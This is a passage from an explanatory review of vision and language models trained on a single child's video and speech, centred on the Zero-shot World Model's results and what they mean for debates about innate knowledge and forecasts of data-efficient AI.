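| V-JEPA 2 | BabyView, 868 hours | 21.5 | 68.0 | 37.3 |
| ZWM, 1 billion parameters | About 7,000 hours of varied video | 74.0 | 96.1 | 61.0 |
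| DINOv3, public version | Internet images | 37.5 | 63.1 | 48.4 |
| V-JEPA 2, public version | Online video | 29.3 | 46.6 | 25.2 |
| Best system trained with labels | Task-specific | 62.5 | 100 | 62.2 |

On optical flow, BabyZWM matches the best label-trained system that also gets only two frames. CoTracker3, a label-trained system that normally follows points through a whole video, scores 58.0% with two frames and 74.5% with all of them, so it would outperform BabyZWM under its usual conditions. On computer-generated videos, BabyZWM does slightly worse than the label-trained systems even when they get only two frames.

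The depth scores need the most care to interpret. BabyZWM beat GPT-4o (65.0%), Gemini 1.5 (64.1%) and GPT-4-Turbo (50.5%), but these models date from 2024 and have since been replaced by much stronger ones, which Aw and colleagues did not test. Several of the specialised depth systems in the comparison use only one picture, while ZWM gets two. People who saw a single picture scored 84.5%. The fairest specialist comparison is FoundationStereo, which uses both pictures and got every answer right.

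The depth test is also small. Aw and colleagues give its size as 164 pairs of points, but the scores in the table work out to whole numbers of answers with 103 pairs and not with 164. If the test has 103 pairs, the larger BabyZWM got five more answers wrong than the smaller one, which could be chance. BabyZWM's lead of more than 15 percentage points over DINOv3 and V-JEPA 2, which were also given both pictures, is too large to be explained by chance.

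The table also shows how much ZWM loses by learning from children's video. When trained on about eight times as much video from much more varied sources, the larger network scores nine points higher on flow, seven on depth and eleven on segmentation. ZWM can therefore learn most of what video can teach it about motion from children's video, but rather less of what video can teach it about objects.

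### DINOv3 and V-JEPA 2 on the same footage

DINOv3 and V-JEPA 2 produce features and have no built-in way to answer these questions, so Aw and colleagues gave them a simple readout called feature matching. To follow a point, it finds the patch in the second picture whose features are most similar to those of the patch around that point. To segment an object, it groups patches whose features resemble those of a starting patch. The researchers tried many network layers and thresholds and kept the best result for each of the two models, which should favor them in the comparison.

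Even so, feature matching probably understates what the rivals learned. The V-JEPA 2 model trained on BabyView scored 53.5% on ImageNet with a linear probe, so its features held a good deal of information about objects. Feature matching also reversed the order in which ZWM's own readout ranked two 170-million-parameter ZWMs on flow. With feature matching, the model trained on 7,000 varied hours scored 45.5% and BabyZWM scored 52.6%. With ZWM's readout, they scored 71.3% and 61.6%.

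The segmentation scores also depend on image size. DINOv3 trained on BabyView is about a point behind BabyZWM at 256 pixels, but moves ahead at 512 pixels with 51.9%. DINOv3 uses larger patches than ZWM, so its grid is coarser at 256 pixels, but at 512 it has four times as many pixels. Neither comparison is quite even, so the two models are best treated as equal on this test.

BabyZWM's lead on flow is harder to explain away, because it scored 52.6% to DINOv3's 34.9% when both used feature matching. This makes sense, since ZWM's training, unlike DINOv3's, requires it to find where each part of one frame went in the next.

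### Short physical events

No existing test suited ZWM's short time span, so Aw and colleagues made their own. Each item has two frames in which a hand acts on one or two objects. The network gets the first frame, a small patch showing where the hand is in the second frame, and some unchanged patches from the border to show that the camera did not move. It has to predict the rest of the second frame. People marked the hand's position, taking care that the patch did not reveal the object's position.

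The items fall into five categories. In cohesion items, an object should move as a whole when the hand moves it. Two categories concern support, with the hand moving either the upper or the lower of two stacked objects. In force transfer items, a pushed object sets another in motion, and in force separation items, a moving object leaves another where it is.

A prediction counts as correct if it is closer to the real second frame than to the first. The larger BabyZWM got 95% to 99% right, depending on the measure of closeness. The public V-JEPA 2, trained on far more video, got 96%. The V-JEPA 2 trained on BabyView got only 37%, so its predictions were usually closer to the first frame than to the real second one. This agrees with the SAYCam result, where a V-JEPA trained on children's footage also failed. The two tests differ, though, so this result doesn't settle whether the SAYCam model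 learned any physics.

The standard is lenient because it compares whole pictures. A network that moved the hand and arm correctly but left the cup behind could pass some items, since the hand and arm account for part of the change. Aw and colleagues therefore also measured the object's movement in BabyZWM's predictions, and counted an item as correct if the error was within 50%.

| Category | Correct | Average error in the object's position, in pixels |
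|---|---|---|
| Cohesion | 98% | 6.9 |
| Support, upper object moves | 84% | 22.6 |
| Support, lower object moves | 83% | 21.3 |
| Force transfer | 93% | 14.4 |
| Force separation | 99% | 9.2 |

Given these scores, most of the objection no longer holds. The larger BabyZWM usually moves the right object by roughly the right amount. It does worst on support, where its average error is over 20 pixels, about a twelfth of the picture's width. V-JEPA 2 outputs features, not pixels, so it can't be scored on this stricter version, and the comparison with it uses the lenient one.

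The network's deeper layers gave more weight to the hand than to the background or to random patches when predicting the moved object, as they should if the network links the object's motion to its cause. The paper notes that such weights are only indirect evidence of how a network reaches its prediction.

### One child, in order of age

Aw and colleagues trained one version of their model on 132 hours of video from a single BabyView child, recorded between 9 and 30 months of age. At 10 waking hours a day, this is 13 days of experience, or about 2% of the child's waking time over those 21 months. They also trained a model on a random 132 hours from all 34 children, to separate the effect of less video from the effect of seeing only one child's surroundings.

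The single-child model reportedly performed about as well as BabyZWM on most tasks. The scores appear only in charts, without exact figures, so the size of any difference is uncertain, and the model may not have matched BabyZWM on every task. The result is still surprising because, in the studies of word meaning, a model trained on data from one home did poorly on pictures from elsewhere. ZWM's tests also come entirely from outside the child's home and include street scenes and computer-generated videos.

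The likely reason is that motion follows the same rules everywhere. A cup slides across one kitchen table much as a toy does across another, so many examples from one home can teach a network about movement in general. Names don't work this way, and more hours in the same sandpit would not have corrected CVCL's link between "hand" and sand.

In the hardest version of the experiment, the researchers trained the network on the child's video once, in order of the child's age. They cut the recordings into ten-second clips and shuffled them only within windows of 5 minutes, 30 minutes or one day. The one-day window loosely imitates the reordering of memories during sleep. With all three window lengths, the network performed about as well as the single-child model trained in the usual way.

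Other methods, including CVCL's, have lost much of their performance under such conditions. Reviewing earlier research, Jiang and colleagues explain that a continuous stream is difficult to learn from because neighbouring frames are nearly identical and the content drifts over time. One proposed remedy is to store past frames that differ from one another as much as possible.

ZWM may not need such a store because both difficulties affect its training task less. Contrastive learning has to tell the examples in a batch apart, which is hard when they come from the same few minutes of video. ZWM predicts each pair of frames separately. The content of a child's day changes a great deal between 9 and 30 months, but the way solid things move does not, so later training is less likely to overwrite what the network learned earlier.

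The amount of training remains a puzzle. A single pass that used every frame once as the start of a pair would have about 14 million pairs, a seventh of the normal total. After that many pairs in its own training, BabyZWM had made most of its eventual gains in depth and physics, but only about half of its gains in segmentation. A single pass should therefore lag on segmentation unless the researchers drew several pairs from each frame, but they report no such lag.

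### The training task and the readout

ZWM differs from its rivals in both its training task and its readout. To see how much each contributes, Aw and colleagues trained two variants of the smaller BabyZWM that hid the same share of patches in both frames, then read out every version in two ways. The standard model receives all of the first frame and 10% of the second. One variant hid 45% of each frame, so it received the same total number of patches as the standard model. The other hid 90% of each frame.

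| Training task | Readout | Optical flow | Depth | Segmentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard: first frame whole, 90% of second hidden | Perturb and compare | 61.6 | 94.2 | 49.6 |
| Standard | Feature matching | 52.6 | 87.2 | 41.7 |
| 90% of both frames hidden | Perturb and compare | 54.2 | 71.8 | 47.9 |
| 90% of both frames hidden | Feature matching | 34.4 | 69.5 | 37.9 |
| 45% of both frames hidden | Perturb and compare | 48.2 | 73.8 | 21.3 |
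| 45% of both frames hidden | Feature matching | 12.7 | 54.3 | 16.3 |

The standard combination of training task and readout scores highest on every task. For depth, the training task matters more. Hiding patches evenly lowers the score by at least 20 points, while changing the readout lowers it by 7. Only the feature-matching scores match a set of 164 pairs, so the two readouts' depth scores may come from different sets. For segmentation, hiding 90% of both frames lowers the score by less than 2 points, and changing the readout lowers it by 8.

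The variant that hid 45% of each frame did worst on flow and segmentation, although it received as much information as the standard model. When the network has more than half of each frame, it can fill many gaps from neighbouring patches of the same frame, so it has little need to work out what moved where. The way the training task divided information between the two frames therefore mattered more to ZWM's performance than the amount of information.

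Aw and colleagues acknowledge that SiamMAE had already been trained to predict a heavily masked frame from an earlier one, and they present the readout as their main contribution. The segmentation results in the table support that. With feature matching, BabyZWM scores 41.7% on segmentation, compared with 48.4% for DINOv3 trained on the same footage, so without its own readout ZWM would score below DINOv3 on that test.

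### Comparisons with children and with the brain

During BabyZWM's training, some abilities appeared much earlier than others. Aw and colleagues measured how long each took to make half of its eventual gain, converting training steps into days of ten waking hours. Depth took about 3 days, flow a little longer, physical events about 5 days and segmentation about 12. Segmentation was still improving when training ended.

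Aw and colleagues describe this as broadly parallel to infancy, in which depth from two eyes appears in the first few months and object perception keeps improving. They also warn that the order depends partly on how hard each test is and how they scored it. The days measure how much video the network processed, and the frames came in mixed order from children of different ages, so a day of training doesn't correspond to any particular age. The match is especially poor for depth, because BabyZWM trained on single-camera video and never had two views of a scene until the test, while an infant's depth perception also depends on the two eyes and the visual brain maturing.

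No child has taken any of the tests, so the model's scores can't be compared with a child's. Aw and colleagues use label-trained systems as a substitute, reasoning that people would score near the maximum on such everyday tasks. That is a reasonable guess for adults watching real scenes but a less safe one for a one-year-old, and even adults scored only 84.5% when judging depth from one picture.

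A separate comparison used brain recordings from people and macaques looking at pictures. The researchers fitted a regression that predicted the recordings from each network's features, then divided its accuracy by the highest accuracy that the noise in the recordings allows. In the higher visual areas, the smaller BabyZWM scored 0.97, the larger one 1.01 and the V-JEPA 2 trained on BabyView 0.96. The public V-JEPA 2 scored highest, at 1.07. In all the models, early layers matched early visual areas and deeper layers matched later ones, so this pattern is weak evidence for ZWM in particular. The more distinctive finding is that replacing the usual training video with BabyView lowered V-JEPA 2's score by about 10% and ZWM's by about 2%.

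### Hidden objects, uncertain outcomes and words

The physics test does not cover object permanence, the expectation that a thing still exists when it is out of sight, which is among the best-known findings about infants. ZWM could not pass such a test in its present form because it works with two frames less than half a second apart, so it has no memory of a ball that rolled behind a screen two seconds earlier. Recent papers, including *Tracking Is Not Permanence* (2026) and *Probing Where Surprise Happens* (2026), test video models on hidden objects and violations of expectation, and a version of ZWM with a longer memory could take similar tests.

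The main test also doesn't show whether BabyZWM accounts for weight, because the hand doing the pushing can push a light object into a heavy one and move both. Aw and colleagues ran 12 extra scenes without a hand. BabyZWM predicted that a heavy object, such as a brick, would push a light one along, but that a light object moved into a heavy one would not move it. They call this result preliminary because they judged the pictures by eye and ran each scene once.

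ZWM also gives only one prediction. If a cup may or may not tip, the prediction with the smallest average error is a blurry blend of the two outcomes. The team is building a successor that uses more than two frames and predicts how likely each outcome is.

ZWM learns no words or named categories. It can find the edges of a cup but can't link it to other cups or to the word "cup". Its success therefore doesn't conflict with the near-failure of the word-learning models that Lin and colleagues trained on BabyView. Those models needed speech that matched the video, whereas ZWM needs only the video, because it can learn by predicting each frame from the one before.

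No independent group appears to have published a replication or detailed critique since April. Aw and colleagues plan to release their code when the paper is published. The single-child result most needs checking, because it comes from only one child and its scores appear only in charts. Child S would be a good second case, because the SAYCam footage is longer, though lower in resolution, and researchers have already trained many of the rival models on it.

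## Innate knowledge or better learning methods

ZWM learned from one child's video without labels, but people wrote the procedures that turn its predictions into answers about depth and objects. If infants have something like those procedures, they either learned them or were born with them. John Locke and Gottfried Leibniz disagreed about similar questions around 1700, and developmental psychologists still do. Single-child models give psychologists a new kind of evidence because researchers know exactly what a network started with, but not what a baby is born with.

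### What a baby might start with

Elizabeth Spelke and Susan Carey are the psychologists most closely associated with core knowledge, the view that infants start with a few innate systems for understanding things like objects, agents and space. Their case rests largely on how early and how well infants reason about objects. Other psychologists have proposed innate biases about words, such as a taxonomic bias, which leads a child who hears "dog" to extend the word to other dogs rather than to things associated with dogs, like a lead or a basket.

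The linguist Noam Chomsky made a similar argument about grammar, known as the poverty of the stimulus. Children hear a limited and messy sample of sentences that fits many possible grammars, yet they settle on nearly the same one. Chomsky concluded that something innate must rule out the others. *Do Blind Spots Matter for Word-Referent Mapping?* reports that young children share less than 20% of their first 100 words and about 40% of their first 1,000, but their grammars are highly uniform.

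Usage-based theories hold that the speech around a child, together with the situations in which people use it, has enough structure for general-purpose learning to find the sounds, words and sentence patterns. Raviv and colleagues consider their speech models evidence for something close to this view.

Usage-based theorists accept that babies must be born with some means of learning. The remaining question is how much is built in and how specialised it is. Jeffrey Elman and colleagues proposed in *Rethinking Innateness* (1996) that genes might specify the brain's architecture but not what it will know. Aw and colleagues adopt this "architectural nativism" for ZWM and extend it. They suppose that an infant starts with a small fixed scaffold, made up of an architecture, a learning algorithm and a readout program for each task, and learns everything else from experience.

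### What a success or a failure proves

These experiments can test nativist claims of the form "no learner can acquire ability X from a child's data unless it starts with content C". Because such a claim covers every possible learner, a single learner that acquires X without C refutes it. A failure is much weaker evidence, since it shows only that one learner, trained in one way, did not acquire X from those data.

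A V-JEPA 2 model trained on BabyView failed the test of short physical events, but BabyZWM, trained on the same video, passed nearly every item. The V-JEPA 2 model's failure was therefore not enough to conclude that children's video lacks the necessary information, or that a learner needs some innate physics to use it.

If a model learns an ability without a particular piece of innate knowledge, then the ability doesn't require that knowledge, but children may still be born with it. Evolution may well have supplied knowledge that children could also have learned, because being born with it saves months of learning. The result also applies only to the ability tested, and choosing a ball from four pictures is a small part of what a two-year-old knows about the word "ball". Finally, the model's data must be no richer than the child's. CVCL, which was trained on typed words, and the model in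 Raviv and colleagues' study, which was trained on clean synthetic speech, don't meet this condition, so neither shows that a learner with no innate knowledge could start from the sound that reaches an infant.

Orhan and Lake list reasons why their result could be wrong in either direction. Their networks learn by gradient descent through many layers, which brains probably cannot carry out in the same form. If real neurons learn less effectively, children may need more innate help than the networks did. The networks also gained from cropped and recoloured copies of each frame. It is unclear whether children have any equivalent, though Orhan and Lake point out that the sharp centre of the eye does something like cropping each time the gaze moves. But the networks were also at a disadvantage, with no sound, touch or movement and about a hundredth of a young child's visual experience.

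Orhan and Lake concluded that a taxonomic bias may be unnecessary, because child S's network grouped pictures by kind without labels. When they averaged its features over each of ImageNet's 1,000 categories, the dog categories were close together, as were those for birds, vehicles and food. This is good evidence that a learner doesn't need innate categories to see that dogs are alike. It is less direct evidence about the taxonomic bias, which concerns how children extend a new word. A child could see that dogs resemble each other and that dogs go with leads, and would still have to guess whether a new word for a dog also applies to other dogs or to leads.

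A model's failure is stronger evidence for innate knowledge when many kinds of learner fail and extra data does not help. The single-child models' trouble with subject–verb agreement is weak evidence for Chomsky's view that some grammar is innate, since they trained on 225,000 words, a few percent of what a child in a talkative home hears in a year. The near-failure at forming questions that Bazin and colleagues report is stronger evidence, because five times as much text did not help. But these models all learned from text alone, and a child who hears a question usually also sees what the speaker wants to know.

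### Changing the learner and keeping the data

The most useful experiments for this debate train several learners on the same recordings, because any difference in scores must come from the learner. The table lists one or two such comparisons for each part of the learner that researchers have varied. The tests differ, so scores can be compared only within a row.

| What researchers changed | Data and test | Lower score | Higher score | Guessing |
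|---|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture: six language networks (Qin and colleagues) | Child S's transcripts, grammar | 65% | 70% | 50% |
| Objective: hide patches in both frames, or only in the second (Aw and colleagues) | BabyView, depth | 71.8% | 94.2% | 50% |
| Objective: match two versions of a still frame, or fill in a masked clip (*Do Blind Spots Matter for Word-Referent Mapping?*) | Child S's video, how a toy is moving | 30.4% | 60.4% | 8.3% |
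| Readout: feature matching, or perturb and compare (Aw and colleagues) | BabyView, segmentation | 41.7% | 49.6% | – |
| Replay: none, or about six exposures to each item (Jiang and colleagues) | Child S's video and speech in order, words | 27.5% | 36.4% | 25% |

Architecture made the least difference. Orhan and Lake found the same in vision, where transformers and a convolutional network scored about equally on child S's video. This counts against the idea that children learn quickly because of how their brains are wired, at least when the data are this scarce. Qin and colleagues' networks differed more when trained on the much larger CHILDES text, so architecture may matter more for a learner whose input is closer to a child's full input.

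The training objective mattered most, and the best one depended on the ability being tested. In *Do Blind Spots Matter for Word-Referent Mapping?*, a network that Orhan and Lake had trained with DINO recognised 81.1% of toys and 30.4% of their movements, while one trained to fill in masked video clips recognised 33.4% of the toys and 60.4% of the movements. Both had learned from the same 194 hours of video. DINO rewards a network for ignoring differences between views of an object, including some that reveal its motion. A two-year-old can do both tasks, so either objective alone is probably a poor model of the child's learning objective.

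The same study tested whether an objective modelled on the eye would do better. Each eye has a blind spot, a patch of retina without receptors, and the brain fills in the gap. The researchers reasoned that a network might learn well by doing the same. The usual method hides 90% of each clip in a random pattern. Theirs always hid the same 53% of the picture, made up of the two blind spots and everything outside the central 60 degrees of vision. This method scored 0.7 points below random masking in the word-matching test, and 57.3% against 58.8% on recognising objects in child S's home.

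The biological mask works about as well as the random one because it hides the periphery. Hiding only the blind spots, which make up 6% of the picture, reduced object recognition to 45.4%, probably because such small gaps are easy to fill in from their surroundings. The biological argument is also weak, because each eye normally covers the other's blind spot, and a camera on the forehead doesn't turn with the eyes.

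CVCL and the speech models learned very little from one pass through the data, whereas ZWM reportedly learned about as much from a single pass in order of age as from ordinary training. If that result holds up, only certain training methods need heavy repetition to learn from a child's data.

The readout is the hardest part of ZWM to classify as either machinery or knowledge. ZWM learned from video which parts of a scene move together, but the researchers supplied the rule that parts that move together belong to one object. Spelke's account of core knowledge includes much the same principle. Aw and colleagues suggest that evolution may have wired such procedures into the brain, though they allow that children might learn them or construct them when a task requires it. If the procedures are innate, architectural nativism would have to include a little of the innate knowledge it was supposed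 to do without.

No row of the table tests how much adding a piece of innate knowledge helps. BabyMind came closest with its bias towards objects, which helped much less than changing the objective did. But BabyMind is only one implementation of the idea.

### Experience in a baby's order

A child's brain also gets its data in an order that depends partly on how the body matures. Babies of two to four months can barely hold up their heads, so the scene in front of them changes slowly. In *Curriculum Learning with Infant Egocentric Videos* (2023), Sheybani, Hansaria and colleagues tested whether this helps a network learn. They used head-camera video from 29 infants, about 40 hours from each of three age groups (2 to 4, 6 to 8 and 10 to 12 months).

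In one study, researchers trained video networks in three equal stages, one per age group, some from youngest to oldest and others in reverse. The networks trained from youngest to oldest did best on all three tests, which covered household actions, YouTube clips and the movements of toys. Those trained in reverse did worst, below networks trained on a random mixture, although they had used the same video as the best ones.

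To find out why the youngest babies' view gave models an advantage, Sheybani and colleagues reduced two differences between the age groups' data. They equalised clutter by keeping only frames in which about 6% of the pixels lay on an edge, and they removed differences in how fast the scenes changed by training on single frames. Either change greatly reduced the advantage. A very young baby's view therefore seems to be a good starting point because it is slow and simple. If so, an immature body makes early learning easier without supplying any knowledge of what is to be learned.

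The effect weakened with longer training, so it may matter less to a learner that repeats its data many times. It also came from pooled recordings of many infants. When Aw and colleagues trained ZWM on a single child's footage, presenting it in order of age made little difference, but that footage began at nine months, after the period that helped most in Sheybani and colleagues' experiment. SAYCam and BabyView also start too late to cover that period, so nearly all the models trained on these collections lack data from it.

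Cai and colleagues, who imitated an infant's changing eyesight, also found that networks trained this way behaved somewhat like infants at a visual cliff, an apparent drop covered with glass. In language, ordering the training text by hand has not helped consistently, but Bazin and colleagues report substantial effects when the model's own state determines the order. One such method ranks texts by how much they influence the model's predictions early in training. Children may have no equivalent, because they can't sort through a year's conversations in advance.

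### Does evolution count as pretraining?

An obvious objection to all these comparisons is that a child does not start from random weights. Evolution shaped the brain over hundreds of millions of years, which may amount to training on far more data than any language model gets. If so, the data efficiency gap comes partly from counting only the child's own experience.

The size of the genome limits how much evolution can pass on. The human genome has about three billion letters, each one of four, so it can hold at most six billion bits, or 750 megabytes. An adult brain has about 100 trillion connections. Recording one bit about each would take 12,500 gigabytes, about 17,000 times as much. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador called this limit the genomic bottleneck. Genes have to store compact rules for growing a brain because they can't store a trained one connection by connection.

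The genome's limited size still leaves room for some innate knowledge. The genome could just hold the weights of the smaller BabyZWM, 170 million numbers at four bytes each, if it held nothing else. In practice it also has to build the rest of the body, and much of it has no known function. But a short rule can produce a great deal of wiring, as "connect each cell to its neighbours" does for billions of cells. The limit therefore makes it implausible that babies are born with detailed knowledge of thousands of categories, but it doesn't rule out core knowledge, because an expectation that objects persist might take very little space. Aw and colleagues argue that their scaffold would fit within the limit. That is probably right, but several rival proposals would probably fit too.

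A second reply is that the networks don't start out blank either. Engineers spent decades trying architectures, objectives and settings and kept the ones that scored well, often on datasets far larger than a child's experience. That search resembles evolution, and its results are also compact, since the code that defines a transformer is tiny compared with the trained weights. Aw and colleagues relate this to the computer scientist Richard Sutton's essay *The Bitter Lesson*, which argues that general methods with enough computing power outperform hand-built knowledge. They accept this when data is abundant, but think that a learner with limited data needs built-in structure and that a search such as evolution could find it without anyone designing it.

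The objection is stronger for word learning. Models learn words much better when they start with a good image network, so a child born with good vision would have a large advantage over CVCL. But the child could also have learned to see well before the first words matter, since a six-month-old has been awake for far longer than all of child S's video lasts. Experiments with the present models can't distinguish between these two explanations.

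### Chicks raised on a single object

Researchers can't control what a baby sees from birth, and depriving one of ordinary experience would be wrong. Justin Wood's group at Indiana University controls what chicks see. The chicks hatch in darkness and go straight into a chamber with screens on two walls. In a 2013 experiment, each chick spent its first week with a single virtual object, which swung back and forth through 60 degrees. In the second week, this object appeared on one screen and an unfamiliar object on the other, and the researchers recorded which one the chick stayed near. Chicks go to the object they have imprinted on, so the test needed no labels or training.

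The test is hard because rotating one of these objects can change its image more than swapping it for the other. Chicks chose correctly 79% of the time from the familiar angle and 69% of the time from 11 new angles, compared with 50% for guessing.

The group built a copy of the chamber in a video-game engine, recorded what a camera moving around it would see, and trained networks on those images. Lee, Gujarathi and Wood (2021), in *Controlled-rearing studies of newborn chicks and deep neural networks*, trained convolutional networks on 10,000 images of one object. Pandey, Wood and Wood (2023), in *Are Vision Transformers More Data Hungry Than Newborn Visual Systems?*, did the same with vision transformers and 80,000 images, using an objective that trains the network to give similar representations to frames less than a third of a second apart. In both studies the networks generally matched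 or beat the chicks, and Pandey and colleagues found that larger transformers needed no more data than smaller ones.

The networks and the chicks received about the same number of images if repeats are counted, though the chicks' images were all new. If a brain takes in a new image every tenth of a second, as Lee and colleagues assume, a chick sees 864,000 images a day and about six million in its first week, ignoring sleep. Lee and colleagues' networks went through their 10,000 images 500 times, for a total of five million presentations, and Pandey and colleagues' transformers had eight million.

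The readout is a more serious problem. Lee and colleagues froze each network and trained a linear classifier on labelled images of both objects. In the main version, these images covered nearly every angle. A chick gets no labels and never sees the second object before the test. When the researchers trained the classifiers on just one range of angles for each object, the contrastive networks still scored about as well as the chicks, but even that version used 1,000 labelled images of each object.

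*A newborn embodied Turing test for view-invariant object recognition* (2023) made a stricter comparison by putting artificial agents in the virtual chamber and judging them by their behaviour, as with the chicks. The agents learned to stay near the object they were raised with, but unlike the earlier networks, they were far worse than the chicks at recognising it from new angles. The agents differed from those networks in several ways, so the labelled classifier may not explain the whole difference in results. Still, the networks matched the chicks only when researchers trained that classifier for them.

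Two quite different learners can both pass an easy test, so matching successes are weaker evidence than matching failures. *Common visual learning constraints in transformers and newborn brains* (Pandey, Wood and Wood) therefore uses line drawings to check whether networks succeed and fail in the same conditions as chicks, and argues that the two share learning constraints. *Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks* (Pandey, Lee and colleagues), from the same group, draws on such parallels to propose a general theory that visual systems are "space-time fitters", which adapt blindly to whatever patterns their surroundings contain.

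Another of the group's experiments is hard to reconcile with that theory. In 2024 Wood and several co-authors, including Spelke, reported that object permanence in newborn chicks is "robust against opposing evidence". *Wood's new preprint on object permanence*, a LessWrong post, describes how the experimenters controlled the chicks' experience from the time they were embryos. If chicks keep expecting hidden objects to persist when their surroundings suggest otherwise, they can't have learned that expectation from those surroundings. This is the best evidence for innate content in this debate, and a model trained on one child's experience could not provide evidence of this kind.

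Human infants may not be born with the same expectation. A chick walks and follows its mother within about a day, so it may need to know more at the start than a human baby, which has months to learn. But the chicks do show that evolution can fit this sort of knowledge through the genomic bottleneck, and that a network's ability to learn something from experience is weak evidence that an animal does.

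### Views that a child chose

A head camera records where a child turned, what the child picked up and how close the child held it. A network trained on the video benefits from those choices without making any of them. Orhan and Lake acknowledge this and describe their results as showing what can be learned from a visual stream that the child has already partly structured.

The way infants look at objects seems to matter for learning names. *A Computational Model of Early Word Learning* (2020) compared networks trained on infants' views with networks trained on their parents' views. After 200 naming events, the networks trained on infants' views recognised 16.1% of objects correctly, compared with 8.3% for the others. With more data, they kept improving while the networks trained on parents' views levelled off. Sheybani and colleagues describe an earlier study with a similar result and a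 likely explanation. Toddlers bring things close to their faces, so an object fills much of their view and stands out from the background. They also see a few objects repeatedly, in many slightly different views and a wide range of unusual views.

The advantage is smaller for general vision, since adults' head-camera footage worked nearly as well as child S's. However, the two sets of footage came from different people in different places, and Orhan and Lake caution that an average over nine tests could hide finer differences.

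Children also choose by pointing. The University of Texas psychologist Chen Yu and colleagues fitted toddlers and parents with eye trackers while they looked at a picture book together. Oppenheimer (2026), in *Baby Geniuses*, reports that the children's own pointing reduced uncertainty about what a word meant more than their parents' pointing did. Yu calls this "embodied inference", meaning that children use their bodies to make the learning problem easier before they solve it.

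This objection weakens the claim that a passive learner with generic biases is enough, because the child had already helped select the views before the network received any data. It does not support innate knowledge of objects or grammar, since a child can choose a good view without knowing what is in it. But whatever made the child reach for the cup, perhaps curiosity or simply short arms, may be innate. Samantha Wood, who works on the chick experiments, argued in a 2026 talk that perceptual and cognitive abilities can emerge when a general-purpose network is coupled with a specialised body. The two studies of networks raised like chicks fit this argument only loosely, because their virtual cameras moved without a goal. Lee and colleagues then deleted every image that did not contain the object, so the researchers, not the network, selected the views.

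Passive training can also make a child's data look less useful than they are. A learner that picks its own examples can return to whatever it has not yet understood, but a recording doesn't adapt to the learner. An experimenter could measure the difference by letting one agent explore a virtual home and training a second on a recording of what the first saw. To study this in real children, Aw and colleagues propose teaching ZWM to choose its own hypothetical movements and comparing those choices with the head and hand movements in BabyView.

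## What this implies for forecasts of AI that learns from little data

Most researchers who train networks on one child's recordings want to explain how children learn, but forecasters and investors compare children with machines to predict AI progress. They reason that since a toddler learns to talk from some millions of words, AI could one day need far less data than it does now and could then work in fields where data is scarce. How far the single-child experiments support this depends on which kind of efficiency a forecast is about.

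### Compute, data and fast learning

| Kind of efficiency | What it counts | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Compute efficiency | Operations needed in training to reach a given score | A company matches last year's model with a sixth of the arithmetic |
| Data efficiency | Distinct examples needed in training to reach a given score | A model reaches a child's grammar from ten million words, where others need a billion |
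| Fast learning after training | New examples that an already trained model needs for a new task | A chatbot uses a made-up word correctly after one sentence |

Researchers measure compute efficiency most often. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) found that training a network to the same accuracy on ImageNet took 44 times fewer operations in 2019 than in 2012. The networks all learned from the same labelled photographs, so this gain involved no improvement in data efficiency.

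Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, extended such measurements to language models. They combined the scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into one capability number for each model, C, and related it to F, the number of operations in the model's training:

C = k log F + b

Here k is how much capability a developer gains from extra computing with the same recipe, and b is the quality of the recipe. Ho and colleagues estimated k from three families of Meta's Llama models, because the models within a family share algorithms and data, and found an average of 0.168. Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the operations needed for a given capability fell each year by a factor of exp(0.297/0.168), or about six. That factor is very uncertain, with a range from 1 to 50.

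This formula does not count training examples. A network's training operations depend roughly on its size multiplied by the number of tokens it processes, so a developer can save operations by training a smaller network on more text. In 2022, DeepMind trained Chinchilla, which was a quarter of the size of its earlier model Gopher, on nearly five times as much text with about the same amount of computing. Chinchilla scored better, which counts as progress in compute efficiency, but it needed more data. Cleaner text also raises b, because any gain that F does not explain is attributed to the recipe.

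*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), by Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, charts a different measure, the company's pretraining loss. This loss shows how well its models predict text before any further training, and it has fallen over time. *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (IT之家, 2026), a Chinese news report, says Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish attributes much of the recent gain in AI capabilities to better algorithms and not only to more computing. He adds that most Claude models released in 2026 took under 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. These figures are good evidence about compute efficiency, but they don't show how many words the models learned from. The loss would also fall if Anthropic had collected ten times as much text.

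A pretrained model that learns quickly from a few new examples can look data-efficient if its earlier training isn't counted. Yiping Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, raised a small model's score on 500 competition problems from 36% to 74% by training it repeatedly on a single problem. But the model had already trained on a huge amount of mathematical text, and this training probably drew out skills it already had.

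Estimates of how little data people need can also leave out what they learned beforehand. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, a LessWrong forum post, points out that a teenager who learns to drive in a few dozen hours has already spent almost two decades seeing, moving and talking. Steven Byrnes, a researcher who studies brain-like AI, accepts this but replies that no existing algorithm could turn 18 years of varied experience into the ability to learn driving in 30 hours. The post's author partly disagrees, and gives a 60% chance that a much larger version of an existing system could learn to drive from about two years of varied driving. Nobody has run that experiment. Models trained on a single child's experience allow a fairer comparison, because they start from random weights and researchers can count all their training data.

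### The child as an existence proof

In *Taking Flight*, the investment firm Index Ventures explains why it backed a company working on data efficiency. It makes the usual argument that people learn language and reasoning from a tiny fraction of the data that AI systems use, so there may be better ways of learning that no one has found yet.

A child's brain is a physical system that learns to talk from at most some tens of millions of words, so at least one physical system can do this. The case for forecasting that AI will do the same is weaker, because a brain also starts with whatever evolution built into it, and because knowing that a solution exists is little help in predicting how long engineers will take to find one. Birds showed that flight was possible for thousands of years before anyone built an aeroplane, and the aeroplanes that eventually worked did not copy birds' flapping wings.

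Abundant vision may help a sighted child, but it can't be what makes human learning efficient in general, despite the common objection that children get plenty of data through their eyes. Byrnes estimates that over 99% of the sensory data reaching the brain is visual. Yet people born blind, and people who are both deaf and blind, are about as capable as anyone else except at tasks that need the missing sense.

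Single-child models strengthen the argument that AI can learn a few abilities from little data, because researchers know what a network starts with. When such a network learns to tell nouns from verbs, or to follow a moving cup, a forecaster can point to a working method instead of relying on the brain as evidence. The Zero-shot World Model is the best example so far, because it learned about motion and depth from 132 hours of one child's video without labels.

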